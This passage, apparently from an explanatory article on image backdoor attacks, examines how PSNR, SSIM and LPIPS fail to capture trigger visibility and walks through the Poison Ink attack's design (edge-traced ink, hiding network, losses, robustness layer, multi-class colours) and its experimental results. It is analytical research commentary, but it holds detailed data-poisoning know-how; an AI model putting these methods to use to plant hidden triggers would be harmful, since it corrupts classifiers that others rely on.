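Here l is the layer, H and W are its height and width, ŷ is the scaled list of features at one position, and wₗ is the layer's set of weights. The score is averaged over positions and summed over layers. It is 0 for identical images and has no fixed maximum. It also depends on the network, so LPIPS scores from different networks don't mean the same thing.

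The weights are fitted to human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements, most of them from a test in which someone saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Random guessing would match these choices half the time, and people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. L2 distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Features from three classification networks matched them between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time, even before the researchers fitted the weights.

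LPIPS sometimes has only a small lead over PSNR and SSIM. *JLD* (2026), which introduces a rival measure, tested several scores on pairs of photographs to which people had given clearly different quality ratings. LPIPS correctly identified the better-rated image in 82.9% of pairs, PSNR in 81.2% and SSIM in 78.4%, while the two best measures reached about 93%.

In both experiments, people judged which of two damaged images was better or closer to the original. A score can predict these judgments well without indicating whether a person would notice the damage at all, which is what matters for a trigger.

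### What viewers saw

Zhang and colleagues did ask people that question. They calculated the scores for seven attacks and also showed viewers pairs of images, one clean and one poisoned, and asked which was clean. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, so 50% is what guessing would give. On ImageNet:

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 27.03 | 0.9921 | 0.0149 | 0% |
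| Blended pattern | 19.18 | 0.7921 | 0.2097 | 0% |
| SIG stripes | 25.12 | 0.8988 | 0.0532 | 0% |
| Refool reflection | 16.59 | 0.7701 | 0.2461 | 0% |
| Dotted mask | 38.65 | 0.9665 | 0.0022 | 38.33% |
| Hidden text | 51.14 | 0.9975 | 0.0003 | 51.67% |
| Poison Ink | 41.62 | 0.9915 | 0.0020 | 53.33% |

PSNR tracks visibility rather well here. Viewers always spotted the four attacks at or below 27.03 dB and often missed the three at or above 38.65 dB, but no attack in the table falls between those values.

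SSIM is a poor predictor of whether viewers notice a change. The BadNets patch and Poison Ink have effectively equal scores, 0.9921 and 0.9915, yet viewers spotted the patch every time and could only guess at Poison Ink. The dotted mask is a stronger counterexample, because its SSIM is well below the patch's but viewers missed it in more than a third of their answers. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM ranking of these three attacks matched the viewers' answers, so the failure depends on the images.

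This happens because SSIM averages the scores of all the windows in an image. A patch leaves most of the image untouched, and every window in those areas scores 1. An SSIM of 0.9921 could mean that 99.2% of the windows score 1 and the rest score zero, while Poison Ink's 0.9915 could mean that every window is slightly off. Viewers notice the worst spot first, but averaging reduces its effect on the score.

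PSNR has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because squaring gives large changes more weight. A patch of 13 by 13 pixels that changes each value by 200 appears as a bright square. It covers 0.34% of a 224-by-224 photograph and gives a PSNR of 26.8 dB. Changing every value in the photograph by about 12 levels gives the same PSNR, but appears as a haze or grain over the whole picture.

LPIPS also averages over positions. On ImageNet it separates the visible attacks from the others, but no single cut-off works for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The BadNets patch scored 0.0009 on CIFAR-10, where viewers again caught it every time, while Poison Ink scored 0.0020 on ImageNet, where viewers were guessing. On CIFAR-10, the dotted mask and Poison Ink both scored 0.0001, but viewers picked the wrong image 16.67% of the time for the mask and 46.67% for Poison Ink.

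### Just noticeable differences and masking

The just noticeable difference, a concept from vision science, fits the problem better. It is the smallest change that a viewer detects in some fixed share of trials, often half. A smaller change is invisible for practical purposes, whatever its score.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues tested for such differences directly. They showed people one patch for a second, then another after a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the pairs in which the second patch was distorted. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the same procedure on whole photographs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. In about 14,000 answers, they found a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average LPIPS and how often people noticed its changes.

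That result strongly supports LPIPS, but it covers averages for whole attacks, not single images. All the attacks in the study spread their changes over the picture by adding noise, shifting colours, bending shapes or altering the compression. None used a patch, so the result does not conflict with the viewers' perfect accuracy on BadNets.

The just noticeable difference varies from image to image, even for one viewer, and Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an imperceptible change. One reason is masking, in which a busy background makes an added pattern harder to see. Zhang and colleagues observed that the dotted mask is easy to see in the smooth parts of a picture, and they hid Poison Ink along edges partly because changes there are harder to notice. Their viewer test doesn't measure masking by itself, because they did not vary the background while keeping the trigger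 fixed.

PSNR makes no allowance for masking, but SSIM does, through the variances in its second fraction. Suppose that a trigger adds random noise with a typical size of 2 levels, or a variance of 4. In a perfectly flat window the original variance and the covariance are both 0, and the fraction is

$$\frac{0+58.5}{0+4+58.5}=0.936$$

In a textured window with a variance of 900, and noise unrelated to the texture, it is

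$$\frac{2\times900+58.5}{900+904+58.5}=0.998$$

The same noise costs about thirty times as much in the flat window as in the textured one.

Other models account for masking more explicitly. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) describes a family of measures, based on the visibility of errors, that convert both images into a "perceptual" space and measure the ordinary distance there. One of these, the normalised Laplacian pyramid distance, divides the contrast at each point by the contrast around it, so a given change counts for less where the surrounding contrast is high. The scaling step in LPIPS can have a similar effect, because a small change to a list of large numbers hardly alters the list after it is scaled to length 1.

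These models still combine all the local differences into one number. A faint mark in the only patch of clear sky can be easy for a viewer to see but add very little to that number.

### No agreed threshold

A researcher who uses a score to call a trigger imperceptible needs a cut-off. Two papers from March 2026 show how loosely researchers choose cut-offs.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, designed a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and called the triggers imperceptible at PSNRs between 26 and 34 dB. They took this range from earlier attacks described as invisible, not from an experiment on what people can see, and they report no test with viewers. The typical error is about 13 brightness levels at 26 dB and about 5 at 34 dB. The BadNets patch that viewers caught every time has a PSNR of 27.03 dB, which is within this range.

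This doesn't prove that IU's triggers are visible, since noise at 27 dB may well be harder to spot than a patch at 27 dB. But the other two scores point the same way. Lin and colleagues compared their triggers with those of Univ, an earlier attack whose triggers they describe as visible:

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ, "visible" | 19.30 | 0.8242 | 0.2969 |
| IU, limit of 26 dB | 26.42 | 0.6943 | 0.4144 |
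| IU, limit of 28 dB | 28.70 | 0.7847 | 0.3190 |
| IU, limit of 30 dB | 30.00 | 0.8953 | 0.2799 |
| IU, limit of 34 dB | 34.10 | 0.9064 | 0.1913 |

At the two lowest PSNR limits, the "imperceptible" triggers are worse than the visible ones by both SSIM and LPIPS. Their PSNR is better because Lin and colleagues trained for it, using a loss that adds a penalty when PSNR drops below the chosen limit but has no such penalty for the other scores. A good PSNR is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is hidden. The attacker also has a reason to prefer a lower limit, since in one set of runs the attack success rate was 93.1% at 26 dB and 82.0% at 34 dB.

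The other paper, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), used LPIPS and treated a score above 0.5 as a perceptible change. It searched for new triggers that would activate a backdoor already in a model. By that standard the new triggers were all stealthy, with scores below 0.29, although their SSIMs were between 0.16 and 0.27. A BadNets patch would also count as stealthy, since the paper measured a white square of three by three pixels at 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.107 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. So would all seven attacks in the Poison Ink comparison, including the reflections, which everyone noticed and which scored 0.2461.

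The figure of 0.5 seems to have lost its original meaning as papers cited one another. Abad and colleagues cite *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) for it, and *R-LPIPS* credits it to Laidlaw and colleagues. But Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of LPIPS without the learned weights and took the square root of the total, so a distance of 0.5 on their scale is 0.25 on the squared one. The learned weights change the value again.

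An obvious patch can have an LPIPS of only 0.018, and Ghazanfari and colleagues also showed that the threshold can fail in the other direction. They searched for small changes that would raise the LPIPS as far as possible without moving any colour value by more than 5% of the full range, or about 13 levels. They considered these changes nearly imperceptible, yet nearly all of their ImageNet test images then scored above 0.5.

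Published scores vary widely even for one attack on one dataset. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the Poison Ink paper reports an LPIPS of 0.0009, Tajalli and colleagues report 0.0044, and Abad and colleagues report 0.018. The patches and software settings may have differed. Scores also depend on which images the researcher measures. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, uses a stronger trigger to activate the backdoor than it uses in training. Tajalli and colleagues found a PSNR of 24.2 dB for its poisoned training images and 14.9 dB for the images used to activate the backdoor.

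### Image size and enlargement

The same trigger scores better in a larger image, because the average includes more unchanged pixels. The three-by-three patch from the first example has a PSNR of 22.7 dB in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. In an image of 224 by 224, which has 49 times as many pixels, the same 27 altered values give a PSNR of 39.6 dB, close to Poison Ink's score. Tajalli and colleagues measured this effect with DFBA, an attack that edits the model directly and uses a trigger of fixed size. Its PSNR was 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 and 31.3 dB on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels, which alone would account for a gain of 6 dB.

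Whether the patch is really harder to see in the larger image depends on the display, which does not affect PSNR. If both images fill the same area of a screen, the patch in the larger one is a forty-ninth of the size. If the screen shows them pixel for pixel, the patch is the same size in both.

Conversely, doubling an image's width and height by turning each pixel into a two-by-two block leaves the MSE and PSNR unchanged, but a viewer may now see dots that were too small to make out. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that triggers in their own paper might look invisible only because the pictures were printed small. They added enlarged versions in an appendix and judged that the triggers still could not be seen.

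Enlargement may also explain an odd result in the Poison Ink tests. The dotted mask had almost the same PSNR on both sets of images, 38.65 dB on ImageNet and 38.94 dB on CIFAR-10, but its fooling rate was 38.33% on ImageNet and only 16.67% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so viewers have to enlarge them to see anything, which also enlarges the dots.

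## How Poison Ink makes its images

Zhang and colleagues designed Poison Ink to be hard to see and hard to destroy by simple processing, such as shrinking or rotating the image. The method traces the outlines in a photograph, colours them with a chosen "ink", and uses a neural network to hide the result in the photograph. Each image gets its own trigger, as in ISSBA, the closest earlier design, but Poison Ink hides a picture instead of a string of text.

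### Aims and threat model

The attack has three goals. The backdoored model should classify clean images about as accurately as a normal model. Triggered images should escape human inspection at inference. The trigger should still work if someone flips, crops, resizes or rotates the image before the model classifies it.

The threat model changed between versions of the paper. The 2021 preprint assumed an attacker with full access to the training of the victim's model. In the final version, which Zhang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2022, the attacker only supplies data. This change may be why *BackdoorBench* puts the attack in both categories. The benchmark's own version, *attack.PoisonInk*, takes already processed training and test images as input.

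The work is also confined to digital images, so the trigger does not have to survive printing or a camera.

The second goal covers only the images that the attacker submits to the finished model. But the same network also makes the poisoned training images, which a curator could still catch by their labels. If the attacker poisons randomly chosen images from ten equally large classes, about nine in ten get a label that doesn't match the picture.

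### An idea from watermarking

Poison Ink grew out of the same group's work on catching people who copy image-processing models. Suppose a company sells access to a model that removes rain from photographs. A thief can collect its inputs and outputs and train a copy on them. In *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid the same faint logo in every output. The copy learned to add the logo too, and a second network could extract it from the copy's images as evidence of the theft.

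The method failed if the thief randomly cropped or rotated the images during training, because the logo was then in a different position each time and the copy learned to ignore it as noise. Repeating the logo across the image didn't help, because cropping and rotation move a repeated pattern too. A plain colour over the whole image would stay the same, but the extractor could then learn to return that colour for every image, marked or not.

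The group solved this by tying the mark to the picture's content (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*). If you rotate a photograph of a house, the roofline turns with it, and so does a mark drawn along the roofline. They tested nine ways of training the copy, all with random rotation, cropping and resizing. They never recovered the fixed logo, but they recovered the edge-based mark from 95–99% of the copy's images in eight cases and from 57% in the other. However, they first had to fine-tune the extractor on the output of a sample copy, and without this step they recovered almost nothing.

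### Drawing the outline

An edge is a place where the brightness changes sharply. By default, Zhang and colleagues find edges with the Sobel operator, which multiplies each 3-by-3 patch of pixels by two grids of weights and adds up each set of results:

$$G_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first grid responds to changes from left to right and the second to changes from top to bottom. Take a patch on the boundary between a dark wall and a pale sky:

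$$\begin{pmatrix}50&50&200\\50&50&200\\50&50&200\end{pmatrix}$$

With the first grid, the left column contributes −50 − 100 − 50 = −200, the middle column contributes nothing, and the right column contributes 200 + 400 + 200 = 800. The total is 600. With the second grid, the top row contributes −350 and the bottom row 350, so the total is 0. The strength of the edge combines the two:

$$\sqrt{600^2+0^2}=600$$

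The strength is 0 in a patch of uniform brightness and would be 1,020 if the brightness jumped from black to white across the same boundary. A strength of 600 is therefore a clear edge, and the program marks the pixel at the centre of the patch.

The next step is to colour the marked pixels. The final version of the paper uses an ink with a red value of 80, a green value of 160 and a blue value of 80, which is a dull green. The central pixel gets the value (80, 160, 80) in a separate picture, the trigger pattern, while the photograph itself stays unchanged for now. In symbols, the trigger pattern p for a photograph x is

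$$p=E(x)\otimes c$$

where E is the edge detector, c is the ink, and ⊗ means filling the edges with that colour.

The example also shows why some kinds of processing preserve an outline. Rotating the patch a quarter turn changes the first total to 0 and the second to 600 or −600, so the strength is still 600. Adding 10 to every pixel changes neither total, because the weights in each grid add up to zero.

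### Hiding it in the photograph

The injection network receives the photograph and the trigger pattern together and returns the poisoned image:

$$\tilde{x}=IN(x,p)$$

Poison Ink makes its images with a U-Net, a network that condenses an image into a small set of features and then expands them back into an image. Shortcuts between the two halves carry fine detail across, which helps because the output should look almost exactly like the input.

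Two losses push the poisoned image towards the original:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\text{average of }\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert$$

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\text{average of }\log D(x)+\text{average of }\log\bigl(1-D(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first, the invisibility loss, is a simple distance between pixel values, L1 by default. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures invisibility imperfectly, but found that it works well for training. The best choice of distance varied with image resolution.

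The second loss comes from a discriminator, D, another network that estimates the probability that an image is clean. Training adjusts D to raise this loss by telling clean and poisoned images apart, and adjusts the injection network to lower it by making them harder to distinguish. D is a PatchGAN, which scores small areas of the image separately, so it can penalise a local flaw that would hardly affect an average over all the pixels.

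The invisibility loss keeps pixel changes small, and the discriminator gives the network more reason to avoid telltale patterns. With the discriminator alone, the network would only have to make an image that looks real, not one that matches the original. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing the discriminator made the images only slightly worse, while removing the invisibility loss ruined them.

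### The trivial solution

If these were the only losses, the injection network could ignore the trigger pattern and return the clean photograph. The invisibility loss would then be zero, and the discriminator would have no difference to find. Zhang and colleagues call this the trivial solution, and they prevent it with a third network, the guidance extractor. It tries to recover the coloured outline from a poisoned image and should return a blank map, C, for a clean one. Its loss has a term for each task:

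$$L_{GE}=\underbrace{\lVert GE(\tilde{x})-p\rVert_2}_{\text{extraction loss}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert GE(x)-C\rVert_2}_{\text{clean loss}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the clean loss, and the training averages both terms over many images.

Now suppose that the injection network returns the clean photograph anyway. The extractor then has the same input in both terms, so it must give the same output, g. If λ is 1, the loss is

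$$\lVert g-p\rVert_2+\lVert g-C\rVert_2\;\ge\;\lVert p-C\rVert_2$$

No extractor can reduce its loss below the distance between the coloured outline and the blank map unless the injection network puts some detectable signal into the poisoned image. At the central pixel of the earlier patch, for example, the red value should be 80 in one case and, if the blank map is white, 255 in the other. Without a signal to distinguish the two cases, the extractor has to give the same answer for both, which misses the two targets by at least 175 in total.

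The full training loss combines both sides:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{IN}+\gamma\,L_{GE}$$

The paper doesn't write out the injection network's loss, but it presumably adds the invisibility and adversarial losses. In their watermarking work, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.01 and the pixel loss a weight of 1. For Poison Ink they set γ to 1 and say that the extractor makes the trivial solution impossible. The extractor only raises that solution's loss, which could still be the lowest available if γ were small enough.

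The clean loss also keeps the networks from reducing the extraction loss to zero without hiding a signal. The outline comes from the photograph itself, so if the ink were always green, the extractor could find the edges of an unaltered photograph and colour them green. The injection network could then return the clean photograph, and the extraction loss would still be zero. But the extractor would draw the same green outline for clean images, which the clean loss penalises.

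The earlier watermarking system had a simpler form of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed the clean loss, the extractor output the hidden logo even for images that had never contained it.

### The interference layer

Resizing an image may destroy a hidden signal that the extractor could read in an unaltered copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore put an interference layer between the injection network and the extractor during training. The layer applies a series of operations, including cropping, resizing, flipping and rotation, each with a 50% chance of affecting any given image. To keep the extraction loss low, the injection network has to hide the outline in a form that the extractor can still recover after these changes.

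Poison Ink's layout resembles that of *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier system for hiding messages in images, which uses an encoder, a noise layer, a decoder and an adversary. *HiDDeN* hides a string of bits, while Poison Ink hides a coloured picture.

*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) describes two limits of noise layers. The robustness they provide depends on the distortions used in training and may not extend to others. The distortions must also be differentiable, meaning that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to the image before distortion would affect the loss. JPEG compression is not differentiable because it rounds numbers, so a small change to the input often leaves the output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead trained on approximations that remove fine detail roughly as JPEG does, and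 their models withstood real JPEG compression.

Training with many distortions can also be difficult. When Zhang and colleagues used all the distortions from the start in their edge-based watermarking system, the colours of the marked photographs drifted badly. They had to add the distortions one at a time, letting training settle before each new one.

When Zhang and colleagues trained Poison Ink without the interference layer, the attack still worked on unprocessed images but usually failed on resized ones.

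### What the attacker keeps

Once training ends, the attacker discards the guidance extractor, the interference layer and the discriminator. The attacker then uses the edge detector, the chosen ink and the injection network to make the poisoned training images and, later, the images that trigger the backdoor. This step is quick. The group's earlier hiding network, also a U-Net, took about five milliseconds to process a 256-by-256-pixel image on a graphics processor.

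In watermarking, the owner has to keep the extractor because it provides the evidence. In the backdoor attack, the victim's classifier has to learn the hidden signal without the extractor. The classifier isn't trained to recover an outline, so it may not learn the ink even if the extractor recovers it perfectly. The attack did fail at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Why edges?

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for putting the ink on edges: classifiers detect edges easily, edges survive common transformations, and changes to fine detail are hard to see. Their evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

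Zhang and colleagues infer that a classifier should learn an edge-based trigger easily and that the trigger shouldn't interfere with its normal work. They base this on other researchers' findings that the early layers of an image classifier respond to simple structures such as edges, while its final answer often depends more on texture. They measured accuracy on clean images but didn't test whether the early layers were responsible for learning the trigger. When they used the same injection network to hide a fixed picture instead of the outline, the attack failed. This shows that the choice of hidden picture matters, but the reason remains untested.

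The argument also has a gap. Every photograph has edges, so detecting them can't distinguish a poisoned image from a clean one. The classifier has to detect the traces of the ink, which are far fainter than the edges. In the example patch, brightness jumps by 150 levels at the edge, whereas the typical change in a Poison Ink photograph is about 2 levels.

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about transformations much more thoroughly, processing triggered images in several ways and comparing the results with those of other attacks. But they call the trigger "inherently robust", and their own test without the interference layer contradicts this, because resizing usually defeated the attack even though the outline was still there. Edges aren't sufficient for the robustness, though they may be necessary. The best evidence that edges contribute comes from the watermarking work, where Zhang and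 colleagues also tried adding random transformations to the training of the older, fixed-logo system, without success.

The claim that edges hide changes well has a long history in steganography. Zhu and colleagues describe an older method, HUGO, that penalizes changes less along edges and in heavily textured areas, so it tends to put its message there. The viewer test by Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of edges, so the claim has not been shown to hold for Poison Ink.

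It is also unclear how closely the changes follow the edges. The injection network receives an outline, but none of its losses requires it to alter only those pixels. In the earlier watermarking system, Zhang and colleagues magnified the difference between marked and unmarked images ten times and could see no trace of the hidden logo's shape. Poison Ink's network could also spread some of its signal outside the edges. The attack often still worked after Zhang and colleagues replaced the edge areas of triggered images, which suggests that it does.

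Two of the reasons can also conflict. Edges are part of an image's fine detail, and Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that compression and blurring remove faint, fine detail first. These operations therefore do the most damage where a mark is hardest to see. Cropping and rotation, by contrast, move the mark without necessarily weakening it. The argument that edges keep their place in the picture applies to cropping and rotation, but gives little reason to expect the ink to survive heavy compression.

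### One colour for each target class

During training, Zhang and colleagues colour each outline with a randomly chosen ink, so the attacker can use a single injection network to hide any colour. Random colours also help prevent the trivial solution, because the extractor can't infer the right colour from an unaltered photograph.

To attack one target class, the attacker uses the same ink for every poisoned image. To attack several, the attacker assigns an ink colour to each class. Images with a green outline might get the label "airplane", and images with an orange outline the label "ship". The classifier can then learn to associate each colour with its class. Later, the attacker can pick which wrong label the classifier gives a photograph of a dog by changing the ink colour. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten colours, one for each class in CIFAR-10.

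In the watermarking paper, Zhang and colleagues spaced the values in each colour channel 20 steps apart and reserved white for "no mark". Values from 0 to 240 give 13 options per channel and 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 available colours, enough to encode 11 bits. They counted a colour as recovered if no channel was off by more than 10, half the spacing. Both versions of the Poison Ink paper use inks that fit this scheme, (240, 120, 20) in the preprint and (80, 160, 80) in the final version.

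Training one network to hide many marks may make them easier to see. In the group's earlier system, a network trained for a single logo reached a PSNR of 47.76 dB, while one trained for ten logos reached 41.87 dB with the same logo. The typical error rose from about 1 brightness level to about 2.

More target classes also mean fewer examples of each colour. Zhang and colleagues count the poisoning rate over all colours together, so if ten colours share a 10% rate equally, each appears in 1% of the training images.

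## What the Poison Ink experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a classifier learns the hidden ink, and whether the backdoor still works after someone processes the image. Their main results depend on a training method that an attacker can't arrange if they only supply data. In the few tests they repeated without that method, Poison Ink was clearly less robust.

### Datasets and basic results

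The experiments used all of CIFAR-10 and randomly chosen classes from three larger datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 13 | 64 × 64 | 4,772 | 293 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 224 × 224 | 126,689 | 5,000 |
| VGG-Face faces | 500 | 224 × 224 | 135,712 | 3,147 |

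Unless stated otherwise, the victim's model was the standard image classifier VGG-19, the poisoning rate was 10%, and the target was the first class in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared Poison Ink with six earlier attacks: the BadNets patch, a blended pattern, the SIG stripes, Refool's reflections, the dotted mask, and text hidden in the last bits.

Poison Ink nearly always worked on unprocessed images. The attack success rate was 99.92% on CIFAR-10, 98.48% on ImageNet, 98.63% on traffic signs and 99.44% on faces. With three other network designs on CIFAR-10, it was between 99.76% and 100%.

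The backdoor did little harm to accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, on faces and with the three other networks, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. It rose by one point on traffic signs, but that is only three of the 293 test images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored VGG-19 scored 92.92% and the clean one 91.41%, but poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model. The paper also reports 91.41% for a clean ResNet-18, one of the other networks, so the VGG-19 baseline may come from the wrong network.

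### Flipping, shrinking, rotating and cropping

A trigger that works only on untouched files is of limited use, because many systems resize or crop an image before classifying it. Zhang and colleagues therefore processed the triggered test images in four ways. They flipped them, shrank them and padded them back to full size, rotated them by 15 degrees, or cropped them and enlarged the result. These are the attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent:

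| Attack | Unprocessed | Flipped | Shrunk and padded | Rotated | Cropped and resized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.00 | 99.98 | 31.46 | 6.08 | 55.34 | 58.57 |
| Blended pattern | 99.98 | 99.96 | 96.40 | 69.72 | 89.46 | 91.10 |
| SIG stripes | 100.00 | 99.98 | 51.84 | 54.20 | 68.94 | 74.99 |
| Refool reflection | 99.36 | 99.32 | 98.70 | 92.00 | 92.24 | 96.32 |
| Dotted mask | 99.94 | 99.92 | 53.94 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 51.15 |
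| Hidden text | 97.32 | 97.22 | 11.12 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 41.51 |
| Poison Ink | 98.48 | 98.62 | 98.20 | 96.10 | 96.12 | 97.50 |

The average includes the unprocessed images, and flipping barely affected any attack, so the other three columns account for nearly all the differences. Hidden text and the dotted mask failed completely after rotation or cropping. They scored about 1%, which is what a model that ignored the trigger would score with 100 classes.

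Poison Ink had the best average, but Refool was only 1.18 points behind. On CIFAR-10, Poison Ink was not the most robust attack:

| Attack | Unprocessed | Flipped | Shrunk and padded | Rotated | Cropped and resized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.00 | 99.98 | 22.00 | 77.26 | 39.77 | 67.80 |
| Blended pattern | 99.82 | 99.79 | 92.39 | 98.95 | 74.34 | 93.06 |
| SIG stripes | 99.92 | 99.95 | 99.86 | 99.80 | 97.62 | 99.43 |
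| Refool reflection | 93.87 | 93.64 | 89.59 | 93.22 | 93.63 | 92.79 |
| Dotted mask | 99.86 | 99.89 | 9.72 | 68.42 | 8.96 | 57.37 |
| Hidden text | 14.93 | 15.36 | 15.14 | 16.35 | 17.03 | 15.76 |
| Poison Ink | 99.92 | 99.97 | 83.12 | 96.94 | 87.46 | 93.48 |

SIG's average was almost six points higher than Poison Ink's, and the averages for the blended pattern and the reflections were about the same as Poison Ink's. However, viewers in the same study spotted all three of those triggers every time. Poison Ink was far more robust than the other two triggers that viewers had trouble seeing. The results support the claim that Poison Ink is both faint and robust, but not that it is the most robust attack overall.

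The failure of hidden text on unprocessed CIFAR-10 images is surprising because the method's inventors reported a 96.6% success rate on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated the text as random noise and ignored it. However, the inventors retrained a finished model and only tried to make it misclassify one class as another.

The hidden-text model also had the lowest accuracy on unprocessed clean images, at 87.86%, while the other six scored between 91% and 94%. Wrong labels would lower accuracy in this way if the model couldn't detect the trigger.

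Processing the images made the models less accurate on clean ones too. Shrinking and padding lowered the Poison Ink model's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 80.56% to 74.32%, and cropping lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.92% to 85.15%. Zhang and colleagues say that their models keep a higher clean accuracy overall than those of the other attacks, but the differences are very small. On ImageNet, Poison Ink averaged 78.00% and SIG 77.98%, and on CIFAR-10 the blended pattern did slightly better than Poison Ink.

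### What happens without the special training

Zhang and colleagues used an "enhanced" training strategy from earlier research for all the results in these two tables. It transforms the triggered images before the model trains on them, so the model can learn to recognise the trigger even after an image has been processed.

The Poison Ink paper acknowledges that the attacker in its threat model has no control over training, and says that it transformed the training images for every attack to make the comparison fair. That makes the seven attacks comparable, but it doesn't show how well any of them would work for an attacker who only supplies data. The victim might transform the training images anyway, since random crops and flips are common, but the attacker can't count on it.

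They give results without the strategy for only two attacks, Poison Ink and FTrojan. Wang et al. (2022), in *An Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack Through Frequency Domain*, designed FTrojan to spread small pixel changes over the whole image. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Attack and training | Unprocessed | Flipped | Shrunk and padded | Rotated | Cropped and resized | Average |
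|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Ink, enhanced | 99.92 | 99.97 | 83.12 | 96.94 | 87.46 | 93.48 |
| FTrojan, enhanced | 97.57 | 97.35 | 99.07 | 97.59 | 99.46 | 98.21 |
| Poison Ink, ordinary | 99.92 | 99.98 | 39.82 | 96.24 | 82.39 | 83.67 |
| FTrojan, ordinary | 100.00 | 100.00 | 9.99 | 77.99 | 9.56 | 59.51 |

FTrojan is almost five points ahead of Poison Ink with enhanced training but 24 points behind without it. The results without enhanced training matter more for an attacker who controls only the data, so this comparison favours Poison Ink. FTrojan's scores of just under 10% are about what chance would give with CIFAR-10's ten classes, which means the attack failed completely in those tests.

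Poison Ink withstood rotation and cropping fairly well without help, but shrinking and padding made it fail in six cases out of ten. This is odd, because the interference layer is supposed to prepare the ink for resizing. A 32-by-32-pixel image has little detail to lose, so the ink may survive shrinking better in larger photographs. But Zhang and colleagues give no ImageNet results with ordinary training. The 97.50% average and SIG's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore remain untested under their own threat model.

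*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, 2023) argues that stealthy triggers give up robustness and that common preprocessing easily defeats them. The 39.82% result is consistent with this, but Poison Ink's scores after rotation and cropping show that the criticism is too broad.

The comparison also included WaNet and Advdoor, an attack that adds one computed pattern to every image. With enhanced training on CIFAR-10, Advdoor averaged 99.71%, but its trigger was easier to see. WaNet averaged 26.10%, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to its fragility under transformations. But WaNet's inventors assumed an attacker who runs the training, and the average alone doesn't show whether processing defeated the trigger or the model never learned it properly.

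### Removing parts of the design

When Zhang and colleagues hid a fixed picture instead of the outline, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 13.42%, even on unprocessed images. They also tried ISSBA, which doesn't use outlines, and say it failed on CIFAR-10 too, but give no figure. ISSBA's inventors had tested it on larger images.

Without the interference layer, resizing the images lowered the attack success rate from 99.95% to 43.73%. The 99.95% is probably the result for unprocessed images. If so, the test has no figure for the full method on the same resized images. The closest comparison is shrinking and padding, where the full method scored 83.12% with enhanced training and 39.82% without it. The layer probably helps, but these results don't show by how much.

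### Faint triggers and the poisoning rate

A poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 altered images in CIFAR-10, which is a lot for an attacker to place. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower rates, again with enhanced training. The attack success rates, averaged over unprocessed and processed images, were:

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 61.76% | 66.55% | 65.36% | 67.80% |
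| Blended pattern | 84.79% | 89.39% | 90.99% | 93.06% |
| SIG stripes | 98.79% | 99.23% | 99.47% | 99.43% |
| Refool reflection | 75.86% | 87.16% | 89.79% | 92.79% |
| Dotted mask | 57.15% | 58.53% | 57.69% | 57.37% |
| Hidden text | 10.32% | 10.91% | 11.67% | 15.76% |
| Poison Ink | 10.51% | 94.22% | 93.58% | 93.48% |

Poison Ink had practically no effect with 500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 1%, but worked as well with 1,500 as with 5,000. WaNet and FTrojan also failed at 1%, with success rates of 10.83% and 10.92%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs more information to learn a trigger if it is faint enough.

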